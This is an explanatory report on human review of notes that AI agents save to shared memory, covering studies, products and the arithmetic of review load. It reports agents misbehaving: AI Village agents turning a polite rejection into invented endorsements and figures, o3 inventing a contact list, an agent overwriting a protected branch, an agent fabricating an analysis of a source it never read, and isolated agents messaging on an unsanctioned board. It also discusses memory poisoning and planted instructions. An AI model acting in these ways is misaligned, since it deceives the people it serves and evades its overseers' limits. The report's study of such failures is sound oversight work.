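# Human Approval of Knowledge Written by AI Agents

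## What it means to promote an agent's notes

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system, a search engine or a code runner. Many agents also write notes as they work, such as a lesson from a failed attempt, a fact about a customer or a guide to unfamiliar software. Later agents read these notes and act on them, so some organisations keep agent-written text out of their shared, trusted collections until a person has approved it. A few products now include this approval step. Similar checks existed before AI, such as programmers reviewing each other's code before it joins the main version and curators vetting entries before they reach a scientific database.

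### How text becomes memory

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed in use, and on its context window, which is the text it can currently read. The usual workaround is to load saved files into the context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Each session starts with a fresh context window, and the program loads instructions written by people and notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, based on users' corrections and preferences. Claude treats both as context when deciding what to do, but nothing forces it to obey them.

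Memory here means text from one session that software gives to an agent in a later one. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses the word more broadly, for any information or execution state that outlasts a single call to the model, including the saved position of an interrupted job. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the agent stores experience, retrieves it for the next task and stores what happened then, so its behaviour changes although the model's weights stay the same.

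Someone who edits one line in a shared memory file can change the behaviour of every agent that loads it, without a training run. Companies want to be able to change agents this way. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that remember earlier sessions, but this is a product announcement and doesn't explain how the figure was measured.

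The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, illustrates this cycle. It has grown from four agents to 27, built on models from several companies, which share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Kozobarich followed its daily runs as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent has to stop and choose what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a summary and continues with that. The next session's prompt includes the updated file. Kozobarich worries that the summaries keep a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but drop the doubts that went with it, so that after enough summaries the next session receives only the conclusion.

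### One wrong note

In the Village's project on global poverty, agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and pitched it to nonprofits. Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents turned the reply into "social proof" that the tool was useful, then saved a note in memory that all future outreach should include this supposed endorsement. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

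Memory does not explain all of this, because some models are more careful than others. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's account of its own project, reports that GPT-5 showed the same pattern over Heifer in only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. But if an agent had only misread the reply in conversation, the result would have been one wrong sentence, which anyone could have checked against the original email close by. Because the misreading was saved in a note, later sessions received it as settled fact.

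The Heifer note stayed inside one project, but false beliefs do spread between agents. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how one agent, o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent came to believe in the list, and the group lost more than eight hours. That belief spread by agreement among agents who were working together. A shared store would pass the same belief, without any conversation, to agents that start work months later and have never interacted with the one that made the mistake.

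*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a single bad record. Its running example is a coding agent with a stored note that a repository branch (one line of development in a shared body of code) is unprotected. The note was once true, but the rules have changed, and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the new rules forbid. Across 150 test tasks, with everything else held fixed, the agent reached a correct and safe outcome 80.7% of the time when the key record was right and 38.7% when it was wrong. The share of tasks with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%.

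They then ran 32 sequences of four tasks and wiped the conversation and the workspace between tasks, so that only memory carried over. The agent succeeded on 1.0% of the later tasks with the wrong record, against 91.7% with the right one. This gap overstates the harm done by the wrong record, because an agent with no memory scored zero, so the tasks could hardly succeed without the right record. The single-task test is a better measure of that harm. There, deleting the wrong record cut unsafe actions from 42.7% to 9.3%, but correct outcomes rose only to 45.3%.

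Peng and colleagues also tested approval of each risky action, with simulated developers as the approvers. No unsafe action got through, but the agent reached a correct outcome in only 36.0% of tasks. Blocking an action also leaves the note behind it unchanged, so the agent may propose the same action again. This seems to me the best argument for reviewing notes as well as actions.

The bad record is also hard to spot from the outside. The paper *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted distorted facts in the memory of an agent that works with text and images. Of the wrong answers that followed, 97% quoted the distorted record. When asked to find the fault without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the fault to the answering step, because the record it had cited appeared to support the answer.

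Worse, an error can persist after the rule that introduced it is deleted. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. An agent follows a mistaken rule during a task, the log of that task is used to write new rules, and one of them repeats the mistake. Deleting the first rule leaves both the log and the new rule in place. Their evidence for the full cycle is only suggestive because it consists of associations. Their evidence on storing lessons in general is stronger. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, agents using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they wrote guidance and discarded it after use, but 26.7% when they kept it for later. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

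In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly retrieves a few records, answers a question and appends its answer to the store without any check. The store could end up 99% false with no attacker present, since the agent wrote every false record after the starting point in good faith. This is a limiting case, because real systems usually update and replace entries, and the paper attributes its result to the append-only design when it compares its setup with such systems.

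### What approval is meant to stop

A reviewer's most obvious task is to catch outright false notes, many of which begin as small slips of wording. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman planned to found an academy, but the agent recorded that she "is actively building" it. In the same note, the agent turned her generally supportive friends into supporters of that particular project. Both phrases sound like the source, so a reviewer who does not open it has little chance of noticing the errors.

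Stale notes, such as the branch record, pose a different problem because they were correct when somebody approved them. Knowing where a record came from does not help, since an authentic and unaltered record can become false when the world changes. Approval on the day of writing cannot catch this, so only an expiry date or a later check will.

Some notes apply a true observation too broadly. AAIF gives the example of a user who chooses the programming language Python for one prototype. An agent may infer that the user has a permanent preference for Python. The remedy is to state the note's scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds, such as a single repository, version or customer.

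Approval should also block instructions from outside text, such as a web page or an email, because saving that text must not give it authority its source never had.

### The parts of an approval system

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe most of the process for promoting an agent's notes. They work at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where agents help run X-ray instruments, and they say proposed updates should "become authoritative only after evaluation, expert review, versioning, and approval". Their recommendations come from practice, and they do not measure how well the process works.

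Human approval protects the authoritative store, the shared collection of entries that agents treat as true or as instructions. A note that an agent has written is a candidate entry until promotion moves it into the store. Many systems have no promotion step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that most systems write to memory using a fixed extraction rule, so whatever the rule picks out becomes memory without anyone deciding that it should.

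The branch note, "the main branch is unprotected," is nearly useless on its own to a reviewer deciding whether to promote it. It needs a scope (which repository, as of what date) and provenance, the record of where an entry came from, who or what wrote it, and on what evidence. The output of the command that read the repository's settings would be good evidence, but the agent's statement that it checked would not be enough. Repetition also adds little, because, as Du and colleagues point out, several agents that repeat one reading of one logbook entry do not corroborate each other. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) sets a strict standard for promotion without human approval, under which the support must be independent or explicitly verified, the scope clear, and no strong counterexample known. Human reviewers could reasonably use the same standard.

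Keeping the evidence also helps after a note is promoted. In *MemDoctor*, a distorted record raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

The reviewer is the person who decides on promotion; a model in that role is a machine reviewer. A reviewer needs to see what the entry would change, so *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, shows the difference between the proposed write and the current state and commits the write only on approval. The reviewer must also be able to tell whether the note is true. The engineer who administers the repository can look up the branch settings in seconds, while a colleague from another team can judge only whether the note sounds plausible.

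Besides approving or rejecting an entry, the reviewer can edit it, for instance by adding the date and the repository's name, or defer it until better evidence turns up. Agents should not be able to read a deferred entry. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) also allows a candidate to merge with an existing entry or supersede it. These options matter in a store of any size, because entries that are reasonable individually can still duplicate or contradict each other.

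Rejecting every doubtful note also does harm. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, removing a valid memory raised the failure rate on questions that needed it by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised it by 84 to 93 points. A missing fact can therefore cause about as many failures as a wrong one, although an agent that lacks a fact at least has a chance of noticing the gap.

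Promotion works only if agents can't write to the store directly. The memory system that Anthropic sells for its managed agents lets several agents share a store with different permissions, so an organisation-wide store might be read-only while each user's store accepts writes. The system also keeps a version history that records every change to the store, including which agent and session produced each memory. Developers can return to an earlier version or redact material from the history.

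Withdrawal, the removal of an entry after promotion, can require more than deleting the entry. Du and colleagues recommend that when a source changes, the system should identify the memories and procedures that depend on it and mark them for review. Agents may also need a replacement entry. Peng and colleagues got 45.3% correct outcomes by removing the bad record and 93.3% with a method that checked the facts and wrote a corrected one. The correction also has to be made in the store itself. In an AI Village game, the agents voted out one agent after a technical failure, and an administrator then explained that the failure had been real. Another agent later recorded in memory that the agent voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

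Human approval controls only what enters the store it applies to, and agents may share information elsewhere. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, all meant to work in isolation, had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

### How much people can read

Suppose n candidate entries arrive each day and a reviewer needs m minutes for each. Reading them takes nm/60 hours a day.

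If 200 agents each write five entries a day (figures invented for illustration), reviewing all 1,000 at four minutes each would take about 67 hours. Two reviewers who can each spend six hours a day have only 12. To review every entry, they would have to average about 43 seconds on each, which is enough to read a short note but probably not to open its source.

If the reviewers spend four minutes on each entry, they can handle 180 entries, the output of 36 agents. The other 820 must wait or be added unread. Another 1,000 arrive the next morning, so the backlog would keep growing. The organisation therefore has to hire (it would need twelve reviewers), get its agents to write less, or lower the review burden, which is the share of candidate entries that it sends to a person. Here that share could be no higher than 18%.

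### What gets through anyway

Reading time is only half of the problem, because reviewers miss things. Let b be the share of candidates that are bad, c the catch rate (the share of bad entries that the reviewer stops), and r the share of good entries that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Of all candidates, b(1 − c) are bad and get through, and (1 − b)(1 − r) are good and get through. The false promotion rate, the share of promoted entries that should not have been promoted, is then

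b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − r)).

As another example, suppose one entry in ten is bad, and the reviewer catches half of the bad entries but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates a day, 855 good entries and 50 bad ones enter the store. The false promotion rate is about 5.5%, roughly half of the 10% it would be without review.

Review improves the mix only if c is larger than r. A tired reviewer who rejects at random stops good and bad entries in equal proportion, so the store is smaller than the pile of candidates but just as contaminated. Better notes can lower the false promotion rate as much as better reviewers can. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% brings it down to about 1.2%, while keeping the same reviewer and cutting the share of bad candidates from 10% to 2% brings it down to about 1.1%.

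The formula treats c as fixed, but c presumably falls as reviewers spend less time on each entry, and how far it falls has to be measured. At four minutes per entry, the two reviewers can read only 180 of the 1,000 entries in their 12 hours. If they pick those 180 at random and the other 820 are promoted unread, the false promotion rate is about 9.3%, barely better than with no review. If a filter could place all 100 bad entries among the 180, the same 12 hours of work would lower the rate to about 5.3%, slightly better than reading all 1,000 with the same care. However, the filter would need a way to identify suspect entries before anyone had reviewed them.

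## Systems in which a person approves entries one at a time

The simplest approval system pauses an agent whenever it tries to save something, until a person decides whether to allow it. Several software companies offer or document a version of this. The versions differ in what they show the reviewer, but the reviewer's knowledge of the subject probably matters more. Few of these designs come with measurements. One research group has published records from a small system in use, including a fabrication from after approval became compulsory.

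### Pausing the save

*Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial from the cloud-computing company Cloudflare, includes the full code for an agent that has one tool for searching a knowledge base and another for saving documents to it. The search tool runs without approval because it changes nothing. The developer marks the save tool, which takes a file name and the document's text, as requiring approval.

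The model writes a short program that calls these tools, rather than calling them one by one. Cloudflare's software runs the program in an isolated environment and records every call. In the tutorial's example, a user asks the agent to look for onboarding steps and to write a short guide if there are none. The program searches for "onboarding steps" and, if it finds nothing, calls the save tool with a guide whose first step is to create an account.

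The program stops at that call. The software stores the request, including the name and full text of the proposed document, without adding anything to the knowledge base. The request stays stored even if the agent shuts down, so nobody has to answer it right away.

If the reviewer rejects the request, the program ends without saving. If the reviewer approves it, the software reruns the program from the beginning, reusing the recorded results of completed steps, such as the search, and then saves the document. The document becomes searchable a few seconds later.

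The search for existing documents may be out of date by the time someone approves the save. Suppose a request to save an onboarding guide waits over a weekend, and a colleague adds one in the meantime. When the reviewer approves the request on Monday, the program relies on Friday's search, which found nothing, and the knowledge base ends up with two guides. The reviewer could prevent this by searching again, but the pending request contains little more than the name of the tool and the proposed document. A developer who wants reviewers to see similar documents has to build that feature.

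Approved saves can be undone with a function that the developer writes. In the tutorial, this function deletes the document that the agent added. This works well if someone notices a mistake before other agents have acted on the document.

The tutorial's reviewer can't edit documents. If one sentence in a good document is wrong, the reviewer has to reject the document and ask the agent for another, or approve it and fix it elsewhere. The tutorial also leaves it to the developer to control who may approve. The approval function takes only the request number, so a program can evidently approve a document as easily as a person can. The tutorial's test script prints the first pending request and then approves it without waiting for anyone, which is reasonable in a demonstration.

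### Showing what the entry would change

*memorywire* specifies in more detail what the reviewer receives and sends back. The approval message contains the original request, the agent's identity, whether the agent wants to store, delete or merge a memory, and a comparison of the proposed write with the store's current contents. The agent may also include its reasoning. The reply records the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and, optionally, a reason.

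The comparison helps most when a new note conflicts with an old one. Suppose an agent wants to record that a team releases software on Thursdays. The note looks harmless, and a busy reviewer would probably approve it. If the message shows that the store currently lists Tuesdays, the reviewer can see that someone needs to check which day is right. But when the store has nothing on the subject, the reviewer has nothing to compare the note with and can't tell from the message whether the note is true.

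While a note waits for a decision, it sits in the same database as the approved memories, with a mark that hides it from every search. Approval removes the mark. The reviewer can also reject the note, merge it into an existing memory, or delete an older memory that it replaces, which would deal with the two onboarding guides. Deletions and merges can also go through approval, which is sensible because losing a valid memory does harm too. However, the rules that automatically expire old memories bypass approval by default.

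Approval of any kind is off by default. It must be specified in the request or required by a rule the operator writes. Otherwise, an agent that picks up a false claim from a malicious web page can save it directly, and the log will show only where the claim came from.

The accompanying review interface has an optional feature that tracks which kinds of request a reviewer always approves or rejects. After a set number of consistent decisions, it lets similar requests through without review, although it still logs each one. This could save a lot of work, but the software has no way to determine whether a long run of approvals means the notes were good or the reviewer had stopped reading them.

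Nobody has yet tested the interface with reviewers. Its author plans a study with 10 to 20 operators that will mainly measure whether showing the difference makes review faster than approving everything blindly. This is a strange target, because blind approval takes almost no time. It also doesn't measure the catch rate, even though catching bad entries is the reason to have a reviewer.

He has tested ways to clean up after bad entries get in, using a benchmark he also built. It plants 30 malicious entries in a memory store and scores each clean-up procedure from 0 to 1 on how much planted material it removes, how much useful memory it keeps and whether the bad entries come back. The best of seven procedures deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. Software that scanned the text for signs of an attack scored 0.036, because plausible false statements don't look like attacks.

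This is a good reason to record provenance at the time of approval, even if the reviewer doesn't use it then. The hardest case was a malicious instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. None of the automatic procedures could remove the instruction without destroying the true part, so the clean-up tool sets such entries aside for a person.

### When the reviewer knows the missing rule

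In the systems described so far, the reviewer has the agent's text, perhaps some evidence, and the current contents of the store. Sometimes none of these contains the answer, so the reviewer has to know it already.

*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration by the data software vendor Snowflake, gives an example. Snowflake built a sales agent for an imaginary retailer and deliberately left three business rules out of the agent's description of the data: revenue means net revenue, the fiscal year starts in February, and orders marked INTERNAL are test data.

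A user asks how many orders the company had in 2025. The agent answers 11,450, but it has mistakenly included 559 test orders, and the right number is 10,891. The user clicks the thumbs-down button and writes, "Order count looks too high." The comment is vague, but the software links it to the record of how the agent reached its answer, including the database query and its results.

A language model then reads the comment and the record and drafts what Snowflake calls a case file. The model infers that test orders may have inflated the count, but it can't determine the company's policy. It therefore leaves an open question in the file, instead of a rule, about whether the order count should exclude certain channels, such as test orders.

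The file goes to the domain owner, the person responsible for this part of the business. In a separate review application, the owner answers that rows marked INTERNAL are test orders and that the agent should exclude them from all metrics. The owner then approves the lesson, and the software stores it where the agent can search for it.

Later, a different user asks how many orders there were from January through June 2026. The agent correctly answers 5,451 with the lesson, but answers 5,734 without it.

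The domain owner could supply this rule because they knew something that wasn't in the database. INTERNAL might have meant purchases by the company's own staff, which would be real orders, and reading the database more carefully would not have settled the question. The model helped by making it clear that this information was missing. If it had written a confident rule instead, the owner might still have corrected it, but an owner in a hurry might have just clicked "approve."

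The owner's rule is also broader than the complaint. The user objected to one order count, and the owner excluded test orders from every metric. The owner can generalise like this because they know what the rows are. If the agent had done so from a single complaint, a reviewer could rightly have objected that the evidence didn't support it.

Snowflake measured the effect by asking 33 new questions to two agents that were identical except that one had lessons covering all three rules. The agent with the lessons answered all 33 correctly, while the agent without them answered 16 correctly (48%). Average response times were similar.

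Snowflake ran this test on its own product, using synthetic data. It also chose which rules to remove, and the approved lessons restored them, so a large improvement was to be expected. The result does show that an agent can apply a short approved lesson to new periods, regions and metrics. How often domain owners get the rules right remains untested, because the demonstration was designed so that the owner is right. In a real company, two departments may disagree about what counts as revenue, and an agent would presumably apply a wrong rule to later answers just as well as a right one.

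Only negative feedback produces a case file, which keeps the owner's workload down, but the owner never hears about errors that nobody notices. The agent's count was only about 5% too high, so a user who didn't already know roughly what it should be would have had no reason to object.

In August 2026, Snowflake described Experience Cards, a system for coding agents. It uses the comments that programmers already write when they review each other's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. A language model turns these comments into short cards that describe a problem, its cause, how to fix it and any general advice from the reviewers. The system ignores comments by bots and skips pull requests with fewer than three review comments. It stores the cards locally with the user's approval.

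Snowflake tested the cards on 15 pull requests in which human reviewers had raised 71 concerns, and ran each setup five times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, found 47.0% of the concerns with the cards, 7.8 percentage points more than without them. The larger Opus 4.7 gained 4.6 points. With the cards, the model first did its normal review, then added comments based on them, and could not remove any. The number of concerns it found could therefore hardly go down, and the score doesn't penalise useless comments. Still, the approach reuses judgements that people on the team have already made, so the person who approves a card doesn't have to come up with the lesson.

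### Approval in the middle of other work

Snowflake's domain owner reviews case files in a separate application. Makers of coding agents often put the decision in the chat instead, so the reviewer is whoever was working with the agent when it drafted the note. This person still remembers the conversation and can quickly judge whether the note is accurate, but the note distracts them from their work.

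*How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes a feature of Augment Code's coding agent that lets users approve memories one at a time. Before this feature, the agent saved memories automatically, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Unnecessary and low-quality memories piled up, and users complained that they had no control.

With Memory Review, the agent drafts a memory and the summary of its latest turn shows "1 Pending Memory." Clicking on this opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. Approved memories join the workspace's long-term memory. The company's main design problem was how to show memories without interrupting the user, and a small clickable notice is a reasonable solution. But users can also easily ignore the notice, and the post doesn't explain what happens to drafts that nobody opens.

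The screen shows the draft, but Augment's description doesn't mention a source passage beside it or a comparison with existing memories. Someone who has just had the conversation may not need the source, but they are unlikely to remember every existing memory that the draft might contradict. Augment doesn't report how many drafts people edit or discard. Its description dates from September 2025, so the product may have changed.

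Cognition's coding agent Devin had a similar feature for several years called Knowledge, a collection of tips and instructions shared across an organisation. Cognition was already demonstrating suggested entries in September 2024. According to Cognition's documentation, Devin drafts a suggestion based on the user's feedback in the chat. The user can edit it before saving, dismiss it or ask Devin to write it again. Devin can also suggest changes to existing entries.

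Every Knowledge entry needs a description of when Devin should retrieve it, and users can tie an entry to a particular repository. Both help limit its scope. A user can't extend an entry to every organisation in an enterprise just by approving it in the chat, because that is a separate step that requires special permission.

Cognition has deprecated Knowledge and is moving existing entries to Skills, which are files of instructions for a repeatable task. Cognition describes a more informative approval step for Skills. When Devin learns something about a project, such as how to start its server, it posts a suggestion in the session timeline with a summary of what it learned, the complete proposed file and a "Create PR" button. The button opens a pull request, so in a repository that requires review, a colleague reads the text before it takes effect.

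Cognition now treats personal notes differently from shared ones. According to its release notes, Cognition (2026) introduced a personal memory on 9 October that Devin saves automatically and tidies every night, which is closer to reviewing a whole store than to approving single entries. Since 19 October, Devin can propose changes to an organisation's shared skills even when the user running the session is not allowed to edit them, but an administrator with the right permission must approve the changes. Since 30 October, users can let Devin save their personal skills without asking.

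Having an administrator review shared skills but not personal notes is sensible if reviewers have limited time, because a bad shared skill can mislead Devin in everyone's sessions, while a bad personal note misleads it only in one user's. The drawback is that the administrator wasn't in the session that produced the skill. The user may know that the server failed to start because of a temporary outage, but the administrator sees only tidy instructions for avoiding the problem.

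These systems also seem to face pressure to combine decisions. In November 2026, Cognition began to let users approve neighbouring suggestions about a repository's setup together, though they can still review and decide on each change separately. Grouping saves clicks and may help when suggestions depend on each other, but it also makes a bad suggestion easier to miss among several good ones.

### A shared memory with one operator

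None of these product descriptions includes a record of what reviewers approved over time. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) provides a small one. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the University of Cincinnati, describes a running system in which agents with different roles share a memory and a human operator approves entries.

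They compare the management of shared memory to selective breeding. Agents produce many candidate entries, and some process determines which survive to influence later agents. If nobody designs this process, it still exists, hidden in the default settings. They distinguish four versions.

| Form of selection | What decides | What it selects well | What it can miss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
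| Ungoverned persistence | Nothing; whatever the agent writes stays | Quick, easy saving | Truth, quality and provenance | False entries persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Software applies principles written by people | Compliance with those principles at scale | Anything the principles leave out | Agents exploit gaps in the principles |
| Automatic | Tests or numerical scores | Measurable performance | Judgement, coherence, honesty about evidence | Entries score well without being good |
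| Human-ratified | A person or a governance process | Judgement, coherence, differences between agents' roles | Qualities the person can't evaluate | Bottlenecks and personal bias |

Cuadros and colleagues say that the categories are not a ranking and the right choice depends on what the entry has to do well. This seems right. If an agent notes that a certain command builds a program, running the command is a better check than asking a person, but Snowflake's agent could not have learned what INTERNAL meant from any test. The categories can also overlap. With the automatic approval option in *memorywire*, a person decides at first, and after enough consistent answers the software applies the pattern without them.

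They also worry that agents with a common memory may become too similar. An agent that reviews software architecture and one that criticises formal arguments are useful together because they notice different things. They may start making the same mistakes if they absorb all the same lessons, but without any sharing, each has to repeat the other's errors to learn from them.

The proposed architecture therefore has four layers. Each agent keeps its own memory, which is private unless an entry would be useful to others. Shared institutional memory holds the events, principles and decisions that should affect several agents, and entries need evidence and ratification to be added. An archive holds older research material. Agents can retrieve it with its provenance, and nobody has to ratify it. Project memory covers work in progress and is often temporary.

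This considerably reduces the amount of review, because only candidates for the institutional layer need the full procedure. But an agent can still act on a mistake in its private notes or in an archived document. Something also has to sort entries into layers, and it could put a lesson that needs review in a layer that no reviewer checks.

An entry in the institutional layer can record who drafted it, what evidence supported it, who ratified it and which version it replaced. When an entry turns out to be wrong, a correction supersedes it, but the old version stays on record. Cuadros and colleagues argue that silently overwriting a false entry would lose the information that it failed. Rejected candidates also stay on record, so a later reviewer who sees the same claim can find out that it was rejected and why.

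At the time of the paper, the system had 12 event records, 10 ratified and two still proposals. It also had eight active principles, all ratified by the operator. A separate registry tracked 17 resources and 22 version records after a clean-up on 26 April 2026.

Three false entries date from before the group formalised its approval procedure. They were recorded in an automatic memory file and were plausible enough to go unnoticed until a later audit. The registry now marks the file as "unselected," meaning it never passed the approval process. The group acknowledges that the label doesn't stop the file from influencing agents that read it.

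The registry also includes a candidate version that was marked as failed after review found defects. A revised version passed, and a later one recorded updates to the stores of events and principles. A new agent also joined the system and got access to the shared events and principles while keeping its own private memory. This shows that the software can keep shared and private memory separate. The group didn't measure whether the new agent continued to think differently from the others.

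After the approval procedure was in place, an agent fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The group recorded this as an event and ratified a new principle that agents should abstain when they lack information. They conclude that their system is more a way of learning from failures than of preventing them.

An agent can invent an analysis even when everything in the store is true, so the fabrication doesn't show that the reviewer was careless. The new principle gives later agents an instruction, but the paper has no data on whether they fabricate less often because of it. An agent that ignores its instructions about unread sources may also ignore the new principle.

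### What twenty records can show

Although they come from a single case, the records from this system show that false entries can persist when nobody reviews them, that a rejection can leave a useful trace, and that fabrication can continue even when approval is compulsory. They also show that one operator can run such a procedure at this scale.

They can't show how often any of this happens. An audit found the three false entries, but nobody counted how many entries existed before approval began, so there is no error rate, and Cuadros and colleagues don't claim one. The paper reports no matching audit of the entries that the group later ratified, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between before and after.

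The catch rate is unknown as well. Estimating it would require testing the reviewer on candidates known to be bad. None of the 12 event records counted had been rejected; 10 were approved and two were waiting. The agents may have written good candidates, or the operator may have tended to agree with them. The failed version in the registry suggests that review wasn't a pure formality, but it is only one case.

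Even a perfect result would leave a lot of uncertainty with numbers this small. Suppose someone independently checked all 18 ratified events and principles and found every one of them correct. If each entry has the same probability p of being false, and the entries are independent of each other, the chance of finding no errors is

(1 − p)^18.

Finding no errors in 18 entries is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false promotion rate of up to about 15%, because the chance of that result is above 5% at any lower rate. To bring the limit down to 1%, someone would have to check about 300 entries without finding an error.

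The operator also had far less to read than reviewers in a large organisation, who may face hundreds of candidates a day. Cuadros and colleagues list bottlenecks, the operator's biases and subjects the operator doesn't understand among the limits of human approval. They don't yet have a solution for cases where several reviewers disagree or share authority across teams. They recommend a controlled comparison in which agents do the same tasks with ungoverned, automatically selected and human-approved memory. That experiment would be much more informative than further records from one system, particularly if it included planted errors.

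They also point out that when approval is introduced late, agents will already have saved many notes, and some of those notes will already be affecting the agents' work. The three false entries were of this kind. Approving each new entry does not remove or correct them, so someone has to review the existing store.

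## Anthropic's dreams and the review of a whole store at once

Anthropic offers a feature, which it calls a dream, in which a Claude model cleans up the notes agents have saved by rewriting the entire memory store. A developer can inspect the result before agents use it, and then has to make one decision that covers hundreds of entries.

### What happens in a dream

Dreams are part of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents built on Anthropic's models. A memory store in this service is a collection of text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears to the agent as an ordinary folder, and the agent reads and edits the files with its usual tools. An agent writing a note knows mainly about its own task, so over many sessions a store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries.

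To start a dream, the developer picks one store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Dreams*, Claude then reads the store alongside the transcripts of those sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds lessons from the transcripts. The developer can attach the rebuilt store to future sessions or discard it. A dream takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and the cost rises with the number and length of the transcripts.

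Mahesh Murag, a product manager at Anthropic, gave an example in his launch talk, *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents*. Agents investigate alerts about a company's software. One looks into a slow dispatch service and saves a note on what it found. When the same alert comes back a few minutes later, a second agent reads the note instead of repeating the investigation. In a dream over the past week's sessions, Claude notices that many of these investigations began exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere, and infers that an inefficient retry mechanism may be to blame. The individual agents had missed this because each was working on a single alert.

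A person approving notes one at a time would probably have missed it too, unless they remembered the timing of earlier alerts. This is the best argument for working on the whole store at once.

Anthropic launched dreams on 6 May 2026, the date given in its *Claude Platform release notes*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Anthropic's own post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), is dated 19 May, perhaps because the company revised it. Dreams were still a research preview in November.

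The post also reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw its agents' completion rates go up about sixfold in its tests with dreams. Murag describes the test more narrowly, as one legal scenario in one of Harvey's benchmarks. Neither account gives the rates, but a completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents can have finished at most about 17% of their tasks before.

Anthropic published this result from its customer Harvey. The result measures how often agents finish tasks, not how many of their memories are true. Harvey's agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types, and such lessons can raise the completion rate even if the same store still holds false notes about other subjects. Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone at Harvey reviewed the rebuilt memory, so the figure is no evidence for or against review.

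### Which store Claude writes to

At launch, Anthropic let developers choose between having dreams update memory automatically and reviewing the changes first. The documentation is inconsistent about whether a dream can change the original store. According to the guide, "the input store is never modified". But Anthropic's *Create a Dream*, the technical reference for programmers, describes two settings. The default, create_new, puts the result in a new store that starts as a copy of the original. The other, update_existing, has Claude write the result directly into the original.

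The reference is the better guide to how dreams work now. Its late November 2026 version describes update_existing in detail, including the permission it needs and the error developers get when two such dreams target the same store. The June version of Anthropic's *Dreams* already contained the promise never to modify the input, so Anthropic probably just didn't update that sentence. The release notes up to 9 November don't mention the new setting, so the date of the change is unclear. By default, then, a dream leaves the original store unchanged, but a developer can choose to let it modify the store. This could change again, since Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* warns preview users to expect breaking changes with as little as a week's notice.

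With create_new, the developer can read the new store for as long as they like while agents keep using the old one. If the new store turns out bad after a week, the developer can go back to the old one for new sessions.

With update_existing, Claude changes the store before anyone has reviewed the changes. If the dream fails or someone cancels it, the store keeps whatever Claude had written by then, according to the command-line reference in Anthropic's *Dreams*. Agents could then be working from a partly updated store.

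Undoing such a dream also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's version history has no command that restores a whole store, so the developer has to find the right version of each memory and write it back. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days after they are written, and keeps recent versions for longer only while the memory exists. If Claude deletes a note that an agent wrote three months ago, the old text may already be past its 30 days.

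Nothing forces a developer who uses create_new to review the result either. The sample code in Anthropic's guide looks up the new store and starts a session with it, with no review step in between. A company could easily copy this code and end up with automatic updates by accident.

### What the reviewer sees

In Murag's demonstration, the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers, shows a comparison of the files that the dream changed. One change is the note about the 60-second delay. Claude also merged five copies of an entry into one, removed a stale entry, and added a remark that it had checked a memory against a transcript and found it accurate.

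The comparison makes some changes easy to check, such as a new date in an existing note, but merges are harder. Suppose five notes contain the advice to restart a service when it hangs, and only one of them adds "except during a backup". The merged note may read well without the exception, and the reviewer will notice the loss only by reading all five originals.

Merging notes can also hide how well supported a claim is, because a reader can't tell whether five agents found the same thing independently or four of them copied the first one's note.

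Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value works well when the facts have changed. It goes wrong when the latest session is mistaken, or when each entry is true within its own scope, as when one customer wants American dates and another wants European ones. A reviewer who sees only a note about European dates has little reason to suspect that Claude has discarded the first customer's preference.

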